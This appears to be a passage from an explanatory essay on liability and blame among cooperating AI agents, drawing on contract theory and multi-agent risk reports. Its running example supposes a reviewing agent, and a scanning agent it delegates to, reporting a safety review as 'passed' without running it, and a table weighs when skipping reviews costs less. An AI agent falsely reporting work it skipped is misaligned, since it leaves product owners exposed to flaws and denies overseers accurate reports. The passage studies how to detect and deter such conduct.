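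Other parts of the design carry over less well:

- A second measurement of smoke gives a number to compare with the first, but a second review gives another fallible opinion. In 100 passed patches, it would find about two flaws if the first reviewer did its work and eight if it did not. A single disagreement therefore proves little.
- Gujarat's auditors were separate firms. Several reviewing agents may run on the same model, and choosing among them at random does not help if they all miss the same flaws.
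- Auditors knew that their pay depended on accuracy. An agent's pay goes to its operator, who has to change the agent's behaviour.
- A state regulator could impose the new rules on everyone. Agents from different companies may have no such authority above them.

### Blame in software contracts

When a promise fails, software can sometimes identify the responsible party automatically. Meyer's rule blames the caller for a false precondition and the provider for a false postcondition. It works when the program can test both conditions immediately. *Contracts for Higher-Order Functions* (Findler and Felleisen, 2002) addresses a harder case, in which one side gives the other a function to use later.

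Suppose the release agent gives the reviewing agent a test tool. Under its contract, the tool accepts the name of any test in the patch and returns "pass" or "fail". Nobody can confirm at the handover that the tool will do this for every test. Findler and Felleisen's method puts a wrapper around the tool that checks each use and records which agent made each promise. If the reviewing agent requests a test that doesn't exist, the wrapper blames the reviewing agent. If the tool returns "maybe", the wrapper blames the release agent, which supplied the tool and promised its results, even though the error appears while the reviewing agent is working.

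If the reviewing agent reports a review that never ran, whether the program blames it depends on what the contract lets the program test. If the contract only requires `safety_reviewed` to be true or false, a false "true" satisfies it and the program blames nobody. If the contract also requires a valid receipt for the patch's hash, the program detects that the receipt is missing and blames the reviewing agent before the release agent installs anything. If the release agent installs the patch anyway, it breaks its own promise to the product's owner. Blame here identifies the component that broke its contract, but not who pays for the damage.

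### When the reviewer hires another reviewer

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the chain of contracts. If agent A delegates a task to B, and B passes part of it to C, A has no contract with C. B must check C's work and answer to A for the whole task, even if C caused the failure. B can only try to recover its losses from C afterwards. B also sends A a signed report on C's work, so A checks B's own work and whether B properly checked C's.

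Suppose the reviewing agent passes the whole review to a scanning agent, which reports "passed" without running the scan. The reviewing agent signs off on the report, and a flaw later costs the product's owner $100. The owner claims the $100 from the reviewing agent's operator. If the scanning agent's contract limits damages to $10, the reviewing agent's operator bears the other $90, which gives it a reason to check future scans. But if that operator has put down a $40 deposit and the owner can't collect any of its other money, the owner can recover only $40.

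The owner also has to prove the breach, and a flaw alone isn't proof. The contract could avoid this problem by making the reviewing agent's operator pay for every flaw in a passed patch, whether or not the review ran. The table shows the operator's average cost per patch if it owes $100 for each flaw discovered.

| Share of flaws that come to light | Cost if it runs the review | Cost if it skips the review |
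|---|---|---|
| All | $4.00 | $10.00 |
| Half | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| A quarter | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| A tenth | $2.20 | $1.00 |

The reviewing agent loses money by skipping a review as long as more than a quarter of flaws come to light and the owner can trace them to the patch. If all flaws surfaced, the price of a review would roughly double because the fee would include insurance. The agent might reject sound patches to be safe, so the contract would need to discourage false alarms too.

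Tomašev and colleagues suggest a similar measure for long chains, called a liability firebreak. At set points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human in charge for new authority. They also warn against including a person in the chain merely to take the blame. For example, an engineer who has ten seconds to approve each patch can't meaningfully answer for a review that never ran.

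Nobody has yet tested these proposals on working agents. Liability also has to end with someone who can pay. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) describes arrangements in which software makes the payments but a person or an institution remains the legal principal.

### When the agents belong to different organisations

Finding that person or institution is harder when several companies' agents work together. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) argue that every agent needs an identifiable party who answers for it, because nobody can meaningfully punish an AI system. The Australian government commissioned the report, but the report does not set out government policy. It distinguishes three settings, and a skipped review would have quite different consequences in each.

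In the first case, one organisation runs all the agents. It can log every step and decide in advance which manager answers for the review stage. A skipped review leaves no entry, so investigators can detect it only if the log is complete enough that a missing entry indicates a missing review. Reid and colleagues point out that some harms arise from many individually reasonable actions, with no single decisive step. A skipped review is simpler because one party failed to do one thing. The responsible manager can then correct the process, and the organisation bears the loss.

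In the second setting, several organisations have agreed on common rules, but each keeps its own records, and investigators may be unable to combine them after a failure. Reid and colleagues recommend shared identities, a tamper-evident log and a signature from each organisation on its own entries. They stress that a signature commits the signer to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the action happened. If the reviewing company signs "passed" but an independent tool host has no record of a review, the signature is strong evidence against the company. The common rules can also set out in advance who pays and who decides disputes.

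The third setting is the open internet, where no authority can require agents to identify themselves. A reviewing agent caught making a false report can return under a new name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers could link more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent as untrusted and limiting what one's own agents can do. They leave open how existing law applies to such cases.

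For the release agent, this means treating a "passed" from an unknown reviewer as no review. A $2 review of its own would then prevent $8 of losses on average. If it relies on that report and the review never ran, the product's owner will probably bear the full cost of any flaw.
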